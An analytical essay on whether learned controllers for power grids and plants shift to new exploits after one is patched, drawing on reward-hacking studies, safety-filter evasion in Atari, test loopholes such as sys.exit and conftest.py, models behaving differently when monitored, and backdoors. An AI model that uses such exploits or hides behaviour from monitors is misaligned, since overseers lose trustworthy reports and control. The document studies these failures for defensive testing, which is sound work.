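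The result also depends on how hard the second route is to reach. In one experiment, Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle answer at six levels of difficulty. Two of the five models read the answer in every run when the instructions gave its location, but never when they had to look for it, even if it was in their starting directory. An experimenter who tested only the harder levels might have concluded that these two models don't cheat.

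A controller may also fail to detect the patch. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes a test in which language models, acting as a spam filter, had to decide whether a report of an AI system copying itself out was spam. The rate of apparently unsanctioned behaviour was high, largely because many models hadn't read all the material. For a small network, engineers can flip the lock signal while holding every other input fixed and see whether the controller's action probabilities change. If they don't, the patch is effectively invisible to the controller.

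A language model used as a controller may also recognise the test and behave well for that reason. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, summarise an experiment in which a model complied with harmful requests 14% of the time when it was told that the conversation was monitored, and almost never otherwise. Engineers can vary cues about monitoring in a relocation test, for example by presenting the locked breaker as routine maintenance in some runs and as part of an evaluation in others. If the relocation rate differs, recognition of the test is a possible explanation. If it doesn't, the controller may still have recognised both versions as tests. This explanation hardly applies to an ordinary grid controller, which receives only flows, switch positions and similar data.

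### How many controllers the test needs

A simulator can produce thousands of runs overnight, but if they all use the same trained agent, they provide very little evidence about the training method. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to an individual rat and a training method to a subspecies. Watching one rat in a maze 1,000 times reveals a lot about that rat but very little about the subspecies. Agents trained by the same method differ because they start with different random weights and learn from different data.

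The right unit of analysis therefore depends on the claim. Engineers can run one controller many times to estimate how often that controller relocates. But a claim about what a training method or a flawed score tends to produce requires many separately trained controllers, each counted once.

A standard formula shows how much runs of the same controller overlap. With k controllers, m runs of each, and a correlation ρ between runs of the same controller, the effective number of independent runs is

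n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 20 controllers with 200 runs each and ρ = 0.5, this gives about 40, although the log contains 4,000 runs.

Suppose the engineers have 40 separately trained controllers that all use the first exploit. They assign 20 at random to the real patch and 20 to the sham, and freeze them all. They decide beforehand that a controller counts as relocating if it uses the second exploit in at least half of its runs. The result is:

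| Condition | Relocated | Did not relocate |
|---|---|---|
| Real patch | 14 | 6 |
| Sham patch | 3 | 17 |

By chance alone, the 17 relocating controllers would be split at least this unevenly between two groups of 20 in about one in a thousand random assignments (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.001). The relocation rates differ by 55 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25 to 73. Novelty alone is therefore a poor explanation, but the test can't rule out a stock of exploits, which would also produce a large difference between the real patch and the sham.

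Statistical power falls quickly as groups get smaller. If 7 of 10 controllers relocated under the real patch and 2 of 10 under the sham, p would be about 0.07. With 4 of 5 against 1 of 5, it would be about 0.21. Groups this small are common in the field. Blüml and colleagues used three trained agents with 30 evaluations each. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) trained five per configuration and defends this as a reasonable trade-off given the resources needed to train more. Three to five agents may be enough to show a large and consistent drop in a game score, but a yes-or-no outcome gives less information per controller. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of training runs in advance from the error rates an experimenter will accept.

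Engineers can copy a frozen controller, so they could train half as many controllers by running the same 20 under both the real patch and the sham. They would then need a test for paired data. If 11 controllers relocated only under the real patch, none only under the sham, and 3 under both, the exact paired test would again give p ≈ 0.001.

The result can also depend on the definitions used. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of language-model answers under different rules, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The engineers should set the threshold of half the runs, the margin on line C and the length of each run in advance.

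### How far one result should change an engineer's mind

A p-value doesn't give the probability that a controller pursues the proxy. For that, an engineer has to return to the comparison of likelihoods, which in general form is:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if proxy pursuit) / P(result if quirk)

The earlier estimate of 0.05 for a quirk included only the chance that the controller finds the phase shifter by accident. Novelty can also push such a controller onto the second route, so 0.1 may be more realistic. If the estimate for proxy pursuit is still 0.7, a positive result multiplies the odds of proxy pursuit against a quirk by 0.7/0.1, or 7, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.3/0.9, or 1/3.

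| Probability of proxy pursuit before the test | After relocation | After failure to relocate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 88% | 25% |

The factor of 7 applies only to the comparison with a quirk. In a retrained test, a controller that learns the second exploit afresh may also relocate with probability 0.7. The factor against that explanation is then 1, so relocation doesn't favor a proxy goal over fresh learning. Each control condition lowers the probability of relocation under one rival explanation.

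Multiplying together a factor of seven for each of the 14 controllers that relocated would also be wrong, because it assumes that all 20 are of the same kind. One training method might produce some controllers with quirks and some that pursue the proxy, so the group result is better used to estimate the mixture. If 8 of 20 had relocated, the rate would be 0.4, halfway between 0.1 and 0.7, which would suggest that about half the controllers pursue the proxy.

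Nobody has measured these probabilities for grid or process controllers. Engineers could estimate them by building controllers whose type is known. They could make a controller with a quirk by training a network to copy a script that opens A whenever A is overloaded, without ever giving the network a score. They could make one that depends on the proxy by training it in many versions of the grid with different devices out of service, so that no fixed habit scores well across them. They would then give both groups the same relocation test.

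The estimates would be rough, though a measured range is still better than a guess. If 2 of 20 copied controllers relocated, the rate would be 0.1, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.30. If the other group's rate is held at 0.7, the factor of 7 could be anything from about 2 to 25. Purpose-built controllers may also differ from those that learn an exploit in ordinary training.

### Stated reasons and repeated exploits

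Roth and colleagues argue that repetition is one of two other kinds of evidence that point to deliberate exploitation. In ten-game sequences of Wordle, a model that had read the hidden answer once almost always did so again. They ran 20 sequences for each of three models. Two other models never read the file in this set-up.

Repetition is good evidence against accident, the alternative Roth and colleagues mainly have in mind. It does little to distinguish proxy pursuit from a quirk, because a quirk is by definition behavior the controller repeats. If both explanations predict repetition with a probability of about 0.95, observing it doesn't change the odds between them. The models also remembered their earlier games, so a model could copy a move that had just worked. Everitt and colleagues note a related problem with their own measure of persistence, which counts how many measurements a model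 takes. Language models can get stuck repeating the same output, and the count can't distinguish habit from deliberation.

The other kind of evidence is the reasoning that some models write out before they act. In the traces that Roth and colleagues reproduce, models call a bug a cheat and then write that they will use it. One trace comes close to relocation: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified that the game filled in short guesses with letters of the secret word, concluded that using this would break the rules, and then began investigating where the game stored the word. This is a single selected example, and the first exploit still worked when the model dropped it.

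Such traces are probably some evidence against a simple quirk, since a controller with one is less likely to produce a correct account of what the evaluator will accept. Beigi and colleagues score traces from 0 to 5 on whether the model predicts the evaluator's response and whether it identifies a workable exploit. The top mark requires an explanation complete enough for another agent to reproduce the exploit. In one of their coding environments, visible exploitation appeared only once direct questioning also revealed measurable signs that the model was modelling the evaluator. Those signs could be present even when safety training partly held the exploitation back, so a model that understands an exploit is not necessarily disposed to use it.

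A written reason may also leave out what produced the action. Ulurmak and Kurban caution against treating displayed reasoning as a complete record of a model's computation, and cite work in which monitoring got worse when training pressured models to hide such reasoning. Roth and colleagues concede that intent can't always be determined, since a model may open a file out of curiosity.

Gupta and colleagues recommend treating stories about a model's thinking as hypotheses that need independent evidence, and a relocation test can supply some. The engineers would score the traces from the original simulator before running the patched one, and predict that controllers with high scores will relocate more often. If the prediction holds across many separately trained controllers, traces become an easy-to-check warning sign for that kind of controller. The engineers still shouldn't multiply a factor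 for the trace by the factor of 7 for relocation as if the two were independent, because a controller that can describe a second exploit is also more likely to be able to carry it out. Most grid and process controllers are small networks that produce no written traces, so their behaviour under each patch is the main evidence.

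## What happened when exploits were closed?

No known study has found a controller using an exploit in a simulated power grid, building, water network or chemical plant, closed the exploit, and recorded what the same controller did next.

The closest evidence comes from language models that write software and programs that play games. Almost all of these learners kept training after the exploit was closed, so the evidence is much more relevant to tests that retrain the controller than to tests that keep it frozen.

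### A model with two of its three exploits blocked

Beigi and colleagues trained their code-writing model on incomplete tests with three known loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it would pass every comparison with the right answer. It could call sys.exit, which ends the program before a test can fail. Or it could add a conftest.py file, which the test software loads automatically and which can change how the tests run.

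After about 180 training steps, roughly 40% of the model's answers were exploits, and the share was still rising. Beigi and colleagues then copied the model and trained each copy under different conditions, without telling the copies about the change.

| What could earn reward after the switch | Exploits as a share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests, with only the equal-to-anything object open | 61% from that family after 60 steps |
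| Ordinary tests, with only conftest.py open | 54% from that family after 60 steps |
| Ordinary tests, with only sys.exit open | 49% from that family after 60 steps |
| The complete set of tests | 6% within 20 steps, later 3% |
| The complete set for 80 steps, then the original tests | Back to 25% after 22 more steps |
| Random numbers | 4–7% |

The first three rows count as patches here. In each of these copies, the open family made up 85–91% of all exploits. The total share of exploits was therefore somewhere between 54% and 72%. Without any patch, it levelled off near 65%, so closing two of the three loopholes had hardly reduced exploitation after 60 steps.

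The remaining 9–15% of exploits are hard to explain, since the other two families no longer worked. Some may have succeeded because the patches had gaps. Others may have passed the incomplete tests by a method outside the three families.

### Was the surviving exploit new to the model?

Beigi and colleagues asked whether the model had memorised particular exploit strings or was adapting to whatever earned reward, and concluded that it was adapting. The copies did stop repeating exploits that no longer earned reward. But they were still being trained, and a memorised exploit also fades in training once it stops earning reward. It is harder to tell whether the model found the surviving exploit after the patch or already knew it and merely used it more often.

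A rough calculation helps. Suppose that training multiplies the odds of a rewarded exploit by the same factor at every step. In the unpatched run, exploits rose from 25% of answers at about step 164 to 40% at about step 180. The odds doubled, from 1/3 to 2/3, in 16 steps, which means growth of about 4.4% a step. Over 60 steps, growth at that pace multiplies the odds by about 13.5. If p₀ is a family's share of answers at the switch and p₆₀ its share 60 steps later, then

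p₀ / (1 − p₀) = [ p₆₀ / (1 − p₆₀) ] / 13.5

This gives starting shares of about 10% for the equal-to-anything object, 8% for conftest.py and 7% for sys.exit. Their 25% total fits easily within the 40% of answers that were exploits at the switch. If the model was already using each family at about these rates, ordinary reinforcement at its earlier pace would explain the whole shift.

The growth rate may not have been constant, and a patch might speed up the surviving exploit by removing its competitors. Still, the figures can be explained without any discovery after the patch. They would look different if a family had been almost absent beforehand. Sys.exit would have needed to grow by about 17% a step to rise from one answer in 10,000 to 49%. Each family's share just before the switch would distinguish between the two readings, so future relocation tests should report it.

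One result does suggest that more than re-weighting was happening. Beigi and colleagues questioned the copies about a fixed set of exploits as training continued. The copies became better at explaining the exploit family that still earned reward, and 12 to 17 steps later they began to use it more. A copy that was only repeating a practised exploit more often would be less likely to explain it better first. However, training also reinforces the written reasoning that leads to a successful exploit, so the better explanations and the increased use could have had the same cause and developed at slightly different speeds.

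Freezing a copy of the model would not have settled the question in this set-up, because the model was given only the problem statement. The patch was hidden from it, like the lock in the three-line grid.

In another copy, Beigi and colleagues blocked all three families of exploit but left the ordinary tests as incomplete as before. They mainly discuss what this copy could explain. At the end, it could still recognise that an exploit fails the task, predict that the original tests would accept it, and identify the mechanism in 73% of the fixed examples. For a relocation test, it would be more useful to know how often the copy still passed the incomplete tests without solving the problem, because a rising rate would suggest a fourth exploit. All the copies came from a single checkpoint, so they count as one trained model.

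### What stayed behind after the exploit stopped

In the copy that trained on the complete tests, exploits fell from 40% of answers to 6% within 20 steps, and the share of programs that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49%. The complete tests gave this copy a new score rather than patching the old one, so this result would be expected whether the copy had been pursuing a proxy goal or had only a quirk that fades without reward.

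The model's ability to explain the exploits barely changed while it was behaving well. When the original tests came back after 80 steps, exploits returned to 25% of answers in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Part of this head start must come from the 3% of answers that were still exploits, since they gave training something to reinforce. But the odds of an exploit also grew faster, by about 11% a step compared with 4.4% in the original run. Growth rates at such different stages of training aren't strictly comparable, so this is only weak evidence that the model had kept more than a few leftover exploits.

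Something similar could happen in the three-line grid. Engineers might retrain a controller with line C included in the score and see only clean runs. If the measurement from C later dropped out while the controller was still learning, the old exploit could return much faster than it first developed.

Exploits were also rare in the copy trained on random rewards, but after 70 steps its ability to explain them had fallen from 74% of the fixed examples to about 15%, roughly the level of a model that had never learned to exploit. It would be a mistake to treat random rewards as a cure, because training on noise may well erode useful skills too, including those a controller needs to run the plant.

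### A filter with a gap in Road Runner

Long before these experiments, work on Atari games showed that a closed exploit can reappear when the fix is incomplete. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted agents to learn games without ever making certain mistakes. A person watched each agent for about four and a half hours and blocked every forbidden action. A separate neural network learned to imitate those decisions and then took over the blocking. The agent also received a penalty whenever it attempted a forbidden action.

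In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that a coyote chases. Agents were already known to exploit the game by dying at the right moment on Level 1, so that they repeat part of that level and earn more points than they can on Level 2. Saunders and colleagues therefore made death on Level 1 the forbidden outcome.

The filter blocked the usual exploit, and for a long time deaths were rare. Brief spikes in deaths coincided with lower scores, which suggests they were accidents. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no filter. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote.

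This is a weak example of relocation, because the new deaths earned points in the same way as the old ones, by making the agent repeat Level 1. The filter had probably failed to detect a death in such an unusual place, so the original loophole had never fully closed. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as searching at random for situations that the filter misclassifies. The long delay fits that description better than it fits an agent that already had a second exploit.

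Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames used to train the filter, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without a filter.

Although this experiment is old, it applies to grids better than most. The agent was a fairly small network that learned only from reward, like most grid controllers, and learned filters are a plausible safeguard for automatic switching. A filter trained on examples of bad switching could similarly miss bad switching under a pattern of flows that its examples didn't include.

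### Why the Pong agent never got round its filter

The same method worked completely in Pong, where the forbidden outcome was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. Saunders and colleagues applied one filter to several kinds of agent, including one they had previously trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The filter stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents still mastered the game.

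The agent trained to favour the zone did not relocate its exploit, but it had no second route to find. The only way into the zone is to move the paddle down, and the forbidden region is so simple that about 120 labelled examples taught the filter to recognise it. The agent presumably also had no remaining incentive to enter, since ordinary Pong gives no points for it and each attempt now brought a penalty. The result shows that engineers can close a simple route completely, but not what the agent would have done if another route had been open.

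Pong also shows why a learner might keep sending a blocked command. Even after mastering the game, an agent still tried to enter the zone in about 1.2% of episodes, despite the large penalty. Saunders and colleagues tested whether random choice or continued learning caused these attempts.

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
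|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its top choice | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent stopped attempting forbidden actions only when its learning was frozen and it always took its top choice. During learning, the probability it gave a forbidden action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. It seems to have occasionally forgotten the penalty and had to relearn it.

If a controller is retrained after the patch and returns to the blocked command after a long absence, the cause may be forgetting rather than a memorised quirk. Engineers can check by freezing copies of the controller at several points after the patch. A quirk should appear in all or most of the early copies, whereas behaviour caused by forgetting should come and go from copy to copy.

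### Patching in the middle of a large training run

Developers of language-model agents now close exploits routinely and on a much larger scale. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained teams of agents in 147 environments, many of them software tasks. The developers examined records of the agents' work every one to three days and merged 305 fixes over the run.

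In some tasks, the agents had to repair a fault in an old version of a public software project. The project's stored history sometimes included the human programmers' later repair, which agents could look up. The developers rebuilt the projects so that agents could not reach anything after the starting version through the stored history. In one audit after this patch, 24 of 66 sessions on one set of tasks instead fetched the project or the repair from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others scored 0.05. The sessions with downloads accounted for about 87% of all the reward in that sample, so training would tend to reinforce downloading.

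Zarov and colleagues report that closing one route often displaced an exploit without removing it. This fairly describes what an auditor would see, but as evidence about the agents' goals it has the same weakness as the coding experiment, because some agents may already have been downloading repairs before the patch. If so, closing the stored history removed one source of reward and left downloads as the main one. An auditor could distinguish this from a switch to a new route only if someone had counted downloads before the patch.

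Another of their cases resembles the gap in the Road Runner filter. Agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. They could see the example programs used for scoring and a finished compiler that could supply the right outputs, so an agent could store a table of answers instead of writing a working compiler. To catch this, the environment also scored each compiler on altered copies of the example programs, with different variable names and spacing. One agent stripped names, spacing and comments from each program before looking it up, so its table matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

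The agent did not relocate under the definition used here, because it was still looking up stored answers. The patch had only made this slightly harder. When the developers changed the altered programs more deeply, its table of stored answers failed on 98.6% of them. They think the only complete remedy is to write new programs for every attempt.

The same problem could arise at a treatment plant. If engineers respond to the hourly-sample exploit by shifting each sample a few minutes at random, the controller could treat the water for twenty minutes around the hour instead of ten. It would still be using the same route, even though its behaviour changed after the patch.

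### Closing the routes before training starts

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the LLM-Core team at the technology company Xiaomi, describes much the same loopholes but a different outcome. In early experiments, Xiaomi's model also copied published repairs, for instance by installing a newer release of the project it was supposed to fix. Before the final training run, the team removed later versions from the stored history, deleted leftover files that might reveal the answer, and cut off network access to the published repairs.

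The team then instructed a separate agent to look for exploits in the prepared environments and gave it examples of known ones. The agent found many that the team had never seen in training. After each round of repairs, the team ran the agent again, and it repeatedly found more. They stopped only when it could no longer exploit any of the environments.

This agent kept finding new routes because someone had told it to, so its persistence is no evidence about what a model learns from a flawed score. It served the same purpose as a scripted route or an optimiser in a grid test. The case also shows how many patches may be needed before testers can find no more routes.

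Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run, which trained two models. Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so a rate just under 2% could still mean as many as 500 exploits a step, not counting any that went undetected.

Exploits may move when developers close routes one at a time and stop when they close them all together, but comparing the two projects doesn't establish this, because Xiaomi's team changed several things at once. A grading program set the reward of every confirmed exploit to zero, which changed the score as well as the environment. The model had also trained beforehand on examples in which it recognised and corrected its own earlier exploits. The result is encouraging for the training run, but because no known exploit was left open, it is weak evidence about what the model was pursuing.

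### Exploits that followed one another in games

Hide-and-seek is the best-known case of repeated exploitation in a physical simulation. Dharna and colleagues retell how researchers trained two teams of agents in a simulated playground with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward by staying out of sight, and the seekers earned it by finding them.

In early versions the playground had no edge. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely, so the seekers never saw them. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going too far outside it. After that, the teams developed strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as barricading doorways and climbing over walls with ramps. Later they began to exploit errors in the simulated physics. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall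 and the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers learned to climb on a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground.

Only the hiders provide a possible case of relocation, because the escape behind a wall was their exploit and the seekers lost nothing when the researchers closed it. The hiders' later ramp trick used a different physical effect to reach the same outcome. But their immediate reason to remove ramps was that the seekers had started using them, so the hiders were responding to their opponents at least as much as to the patch. The researchers had also changed the score along with the playground. It is unclear from the account whether the same networks continued after the patch or new ones were trained. If they were new, the second exploit shows what this kind of training tends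 to find, and no individual agent moved from one exploit to another.

In their collection, Dharna and colleagues describe another sequence of exploits, this one in the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents earned reward for damaging enemy units whose shields regrow, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again. By their account, after researchers patched this exploit, the agents ran out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. The game's own software then took over the units and fought the battle competently.

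However, the researcher who describes the escape places it in the first experiments, which didn't yet use the detailed reward for damage that the shield exploit depended on. The order of the two exploits is therefore uncertain, and they were scored differently. A one-sentence summary could easily hide both problems, so any count of relocation cases would need to be checked against the individual accounts.

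### Fixes after which no new exploit appeared

Some exploits seem to have ended with a single fix. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object, and people judged its success from a video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

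This is one of the cleaner patches on record because only the scene changed, and the robot's reward still came from the same kind of human judgement. Other ways of fooling a viewer may have remained, such as hiding the gap between the fingers and the object, but nobody established whether the hand could use them or whether they would have been easier than learning to grasp. The absence of a new exploit is therefore only weak evidence of a quirk.

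The researchers also ended the StarCraft escape by changing the environment. They altered the rules at the boundary so that the game's own software no longer intervened. The collection mentions no exploit that replaced it.

In the game Pokémon Red, an agent received reward for reaching screens that differed from those it had already seen. It stayed in its home town watching animated flowers and water, which kept producing slightly new images. Its developer raised how different a screen had to be to earn reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This fix changed the reward, so it wasn't a patch in the sense used here.

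Fixes like these are probably much more common than the published record suggests, since a second loophole is more interesting to report than a successful repair. Of the projects described here, only Xiaomi's reports a low rate of exploitation over an entire training run. An engineer can't estimate how likely relocation is from the number of cases on each side.

### What is missing for grids and plants

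The software cases probably overstate how quickly a grid controller would find another route. A language model has been trained on text about GitHub, test software and package downloads before its training on a task begins, so it may need very little trial and error to find the next loophole. A network trained from scratch on line flows starts without that background. The Road Runner and hide-and-seek agents are closer to such a network, and both learned their later exploits over long periods of further training.

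Grids and plants also differ from software in that closing one exploit can change the others. In the coding experiment, the loopholes were separate features of the test software, so blocking one left the others as they were. In a grid, physical laws link every route, so lowering the rating of line B to stop one exploit also changes how much room the phase shifter has for the other. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the remaining exploit is as attractive after the patch as before.

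What is missing is a measured relocation rate for even one kind of grid or process controller.

To get a first result, a follow-up to the reactive-power market study could add a second exploit, confirm that it pays, and run frozen copies of the 15 controllers under both the real patch and a sham. For the exact paired test to give p below 0.05, at least six controllers would have to relocate under the real patch alone, and none under the sham alone. The follow-up should also count how often each controller used the second exploit before the patch. Without that count, the result would be open to the same doubt as the coding model's.

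## What does a result say about the cause of an infrastructure failure?

Even a well-measured relocation rate would only describe what a controller tends to do. After a line burns out or a plant pollutes a river, an investigator has to explain one event and say who should fix what. To do that, the investigator also needs to know where the controller's objective came from, what information the controller had, and how the equipment responded.

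### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's way of sorting harms from AI systems. They distinguish four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
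- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so.
- **Structural risks:** the harm arises between several people, organisations or systems, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it.

In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

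The word "knowingly" seems to make misalignment impossible to establish with a relocation test. If a controller moves from A's breaker to the phase shifter, the test shows that its behaviour depends on the alarm, but not that it knew its designers would object. A small network that receives only flows and switch positions has no input about what its designers want.

However, Shah and colleagues use "misaligned" very broadly. In their fuller definition, a system is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor present in the system or its training process, and a wrong reward function is one of their examples. An extrinsic reason lies in circumstances the system knew nothing about, as when an assistant jokes about death with someone at a funeral.

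On this reading, a controller that overloads line C because its score leaves C out is misaligned, whether or not it seeks a high score by new routes. A memorised habit of overloading C would also count as misalignment if the same faulty score produced it. The test therefore doesn't determine whether a failure is misalignment, but it still helps engineers choose a repair.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook on loss of control from the safety organisation Apollo Research, instead divide malfunction into two kinds. In misalignment, a system's goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviate from what people intended. In "pure malfunction", the system stops working as intended for some other reason. Their example is an early language model that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about an unrelated string of characters. They treat misuse as one possible cause of either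 kind.

This definition of misalignment doesn't require knowledge, so a relocating controller fits it more easily. The agent that had no information about the maintenance is harder to classify, because its goal was right and its software worked.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a third scheme, with categories for misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories overlap, as do those of Shah and colleagues, so one failure may fit two of them.

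### A controller with the right goal can relocate too

Relocation is evidence against a one-off malfunction. A software crash or a burst of sensor noise might open A's breaker once, but after engineers lock that breaker, it is very unlikely to produce a phase-shifter setting that silences the alarm in run after run.

A lasting mistake, however, can cause the same overload by a new route. Suppose the designers correctly penalised overloads on all three lines. Line C's recorded rating is 45 MW, but C needs maintenance and can safely carry only 30 MW. At a demand of 120 MW, the controller opens A, which puts 40 MW on C. No line exceeds its recorded rating, so the score is zero. When engineers lock the breaker, the controller shifts 24 MW instead, and C again carries 40 MW.

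This controller reached the same score by a new route and damaged the same line, so it meets every condition for relocation. Yet its mistake is almost exactly the one in Shah and colleagues' example.

Engineers can test for such a mistake by supplying the missing fact. If they correct C's rating to 30 MW, a flow of 40 MW reads as 133% of the limit instead of 89%. A controller that learned to avoid overloads on C should then switch to the legitimate mix of shifting and local generation. A controller scored only on A and B would keep overloading C, because overloads on C don't affect its score.

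For a frozen network, this check works only if training included readings above 100% on C. Otherwise the network may respond badly to the corrected reading only because the reading is unfamiliar.

### Who set the objective, and why

An attacker could train a controller to cause harm, and it would switch to a new route when blocked as readily as a controller whose score was written carelessly. Suppose the attacker changes the score so that the controller earns a point for every megawatt above C's rating. The controller opens A, and when engineers lock the breaker, it turns the phase shifter up to 30 MW, which puts 45 MW on C.

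A further run can show that the attacker's controller has a goal other than keeping the alarm silent. At a demand of 90 MW, no line is overloaded and the alarm is already silent, so a controller with silence as its goal has no reason to act. The attacker's controller still shifts 30 MW and puts 40 MW on C.

But even this run can't show who chose the objective. An engineer who typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign by mistake in the penalty for C would have produced the same controller. So the investigator needs the history of the objective: each version of the score, who changed it and when, what instructions the controller received, and where its training data came from. Intent can also be complicated, as with the market controller that profited from grid congestion, whose makers rewarded profit to expose a weakness.

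*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends analyzing misuse separately from control failures that arise within the system. A relocation test can't distinguish the two by itself.

Failure to relocate doesn't rule out an attacker either. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker plants by poisoning training data. A model with a backdoor may pass ordinary checks if the test data don't contain its trigger. In a relocation test, it could look just like a controller with a memorised quirk, because both respond in a fixed way to a particular situation.

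Thapa and colleagues also imagine an AI assistant in a grid control room. An attacker corrupts a document or update the assistant relies on, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it. The investigator should restore a clean copy of the sources and ask the assistant again. If the unsafe advice disappears, the corrupted source explains it better than a learned goal does.

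Thapa and colleagues point out that checks on a component's origin and integrity don't prove that it behaves safely. Similarly, records showing that a score was unaltered don't prove that it was a good score.

### When the fault lies in the cost function

After a patch, a model-predictive controller with a badly written cost function switches to another exploit every time, provided that one is open and the controller's model includes the patch. The controller has no learned goal. The fault is in the specification, and engineers can find it by reading the cost function.

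Suppose the engineers notice that the three-line grid's score leaves out C, and add a penalty of w points for each megawatt of overload there:

cost = 10 × (overload on A and B) + w × (overload on C) + g

With A's breaker locked and demand at 120 MW, shift (s) and local generation (g) must total 20 MW to bring A down to its limit. Replacing one megawatt of shift with one of local generation loses the planner one point and takes one megawatt off C, so the planner protects C only if w is greater than 1.

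At w = 0.5, the planner shifts 20 MW and leaves C at 36.7 MW, which incurs 3.3 points. The legitimate mix would incur 6.7. The planner still overloads C, even though the engineers included it in the cost function, because they gave the overload too little weight.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a safety engineering method to cases like this. They model a system as a set of control loops and look for ways control can fail even if no component breaks. They stress that an AI system may operate exactly as its makers trained it and still create a hazard.

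Under their framework, investigators examine the control algorithm, the controller's model of the process, the process itself, and the actuators, sensors and delays. A bad cost function would be a fault in the control algorithm, while a wrong rating for C would be a fault in the model of the process. A planner with either fault would relocate, but the two faults need different repairs.

### When the controller learned a different goal

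A trained controller can also fail even when its score is correct. In what Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation, the system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but leads to bad results in new situations. They distinguish this from specification gaming, in which a faulty score rewards the wrong behaviour.

In the three-line grid, training at a demand of 120 MW may not distinguish "silence the alarm" from "relieve line A", because A is the only monitored line that overloads without intervention. Once the breaker is locked, a controller with either goal would use the phase shifter. To separate the goals, engineers could take A out of service and lower B's rating to 70 MW. B then carries 80 MW and sets off the alarm, and a shift of 15 MW silences it. A controller that learned only to relieve A has no reason to make that shift.

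The 2026 infrastructure reviews give this possibility little space. Thapa and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation as one of four problems of control authority, or who or what really determines the outcome. They give it two sentences and cite three works. Judging by their titles, these are a systems-engineering perspective, an article on managing extreme AI risks and a threat model for AI agents, and none appears to be an experiment on a controller.

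Their review covers large general-purpose systems and excludes purely algorithmic machine-learning research, so it might have left out a relocation test on a small grid controller even if one existed.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, give more attention to how designers turn intentions into objectives. On goal misgeneralisation, they cite a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues that reported experiments on agents in simple games. For energy grids, the 2026 paper is mainly concerned with objectives that put efficiency ahead of stability.

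They also interpret the Iberian blackout of April 2025 in these terms, claiming that AI systems on the grid gave no early warning and that the systems' objectives put too little weight on stability. But the paper is a conceptual framework, and they call its empirical scope illustrative. To test this explanation, an investigator would need to identify a particular controller, obtain its score, and reproduce its behaviour in the minutes before the collapse.

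### From a test result to an explanation

The table applies to a frozen test with the controls described earlier, including a sham patch and a check that the controller can operate the second route.

| Test result | What records or further checks show | Best-supported explanation | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocates | The designers' score omits or underweights the harmed quantity | Specification fault, with proxy pursuit if the controller is a trained network | Rewrite the score and restrict authority |
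| Relocates | Someone changed the score or instructions in order to cause harm | Misuse | Remove that person's access and restore a trusted version |
| Relocates | The harm stops when engineers correct a wrong fact | Mistake | Correct the data and check related records |
| Relocates | The score is sound, but another goal predicts the behaviour better | Goal misgeneralisation | Train on more varied situations and restrict authority |
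| Repeats the blocked action | Training data and weights come from trusted sources | Memorised quirk | Patch the loophole and test again |
| Repeats the blocked action | The response follows a rare trigger, and the data or weights are suspect | Possible backdoor | Replace the controller with a trusted version |
| Shows no exploit in either simulator | Logs show a failed sensor, actuator or program | One-off malfunction | Repair the component |

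A controller may pursue a proxy on the same day that a falling tree takes out the line, so explaining the controller's behaviour doesn't necessarily explain the accident. The investigator should replay the recorded conditions in the simulator with the controller's action removed. If C carried 40 MW because of the phase shifter and carries only 20 MW in the replay, the action probably mattered. If C would have failed at 20 MW as well, the exploit may be real, but it didn't cause this failure.

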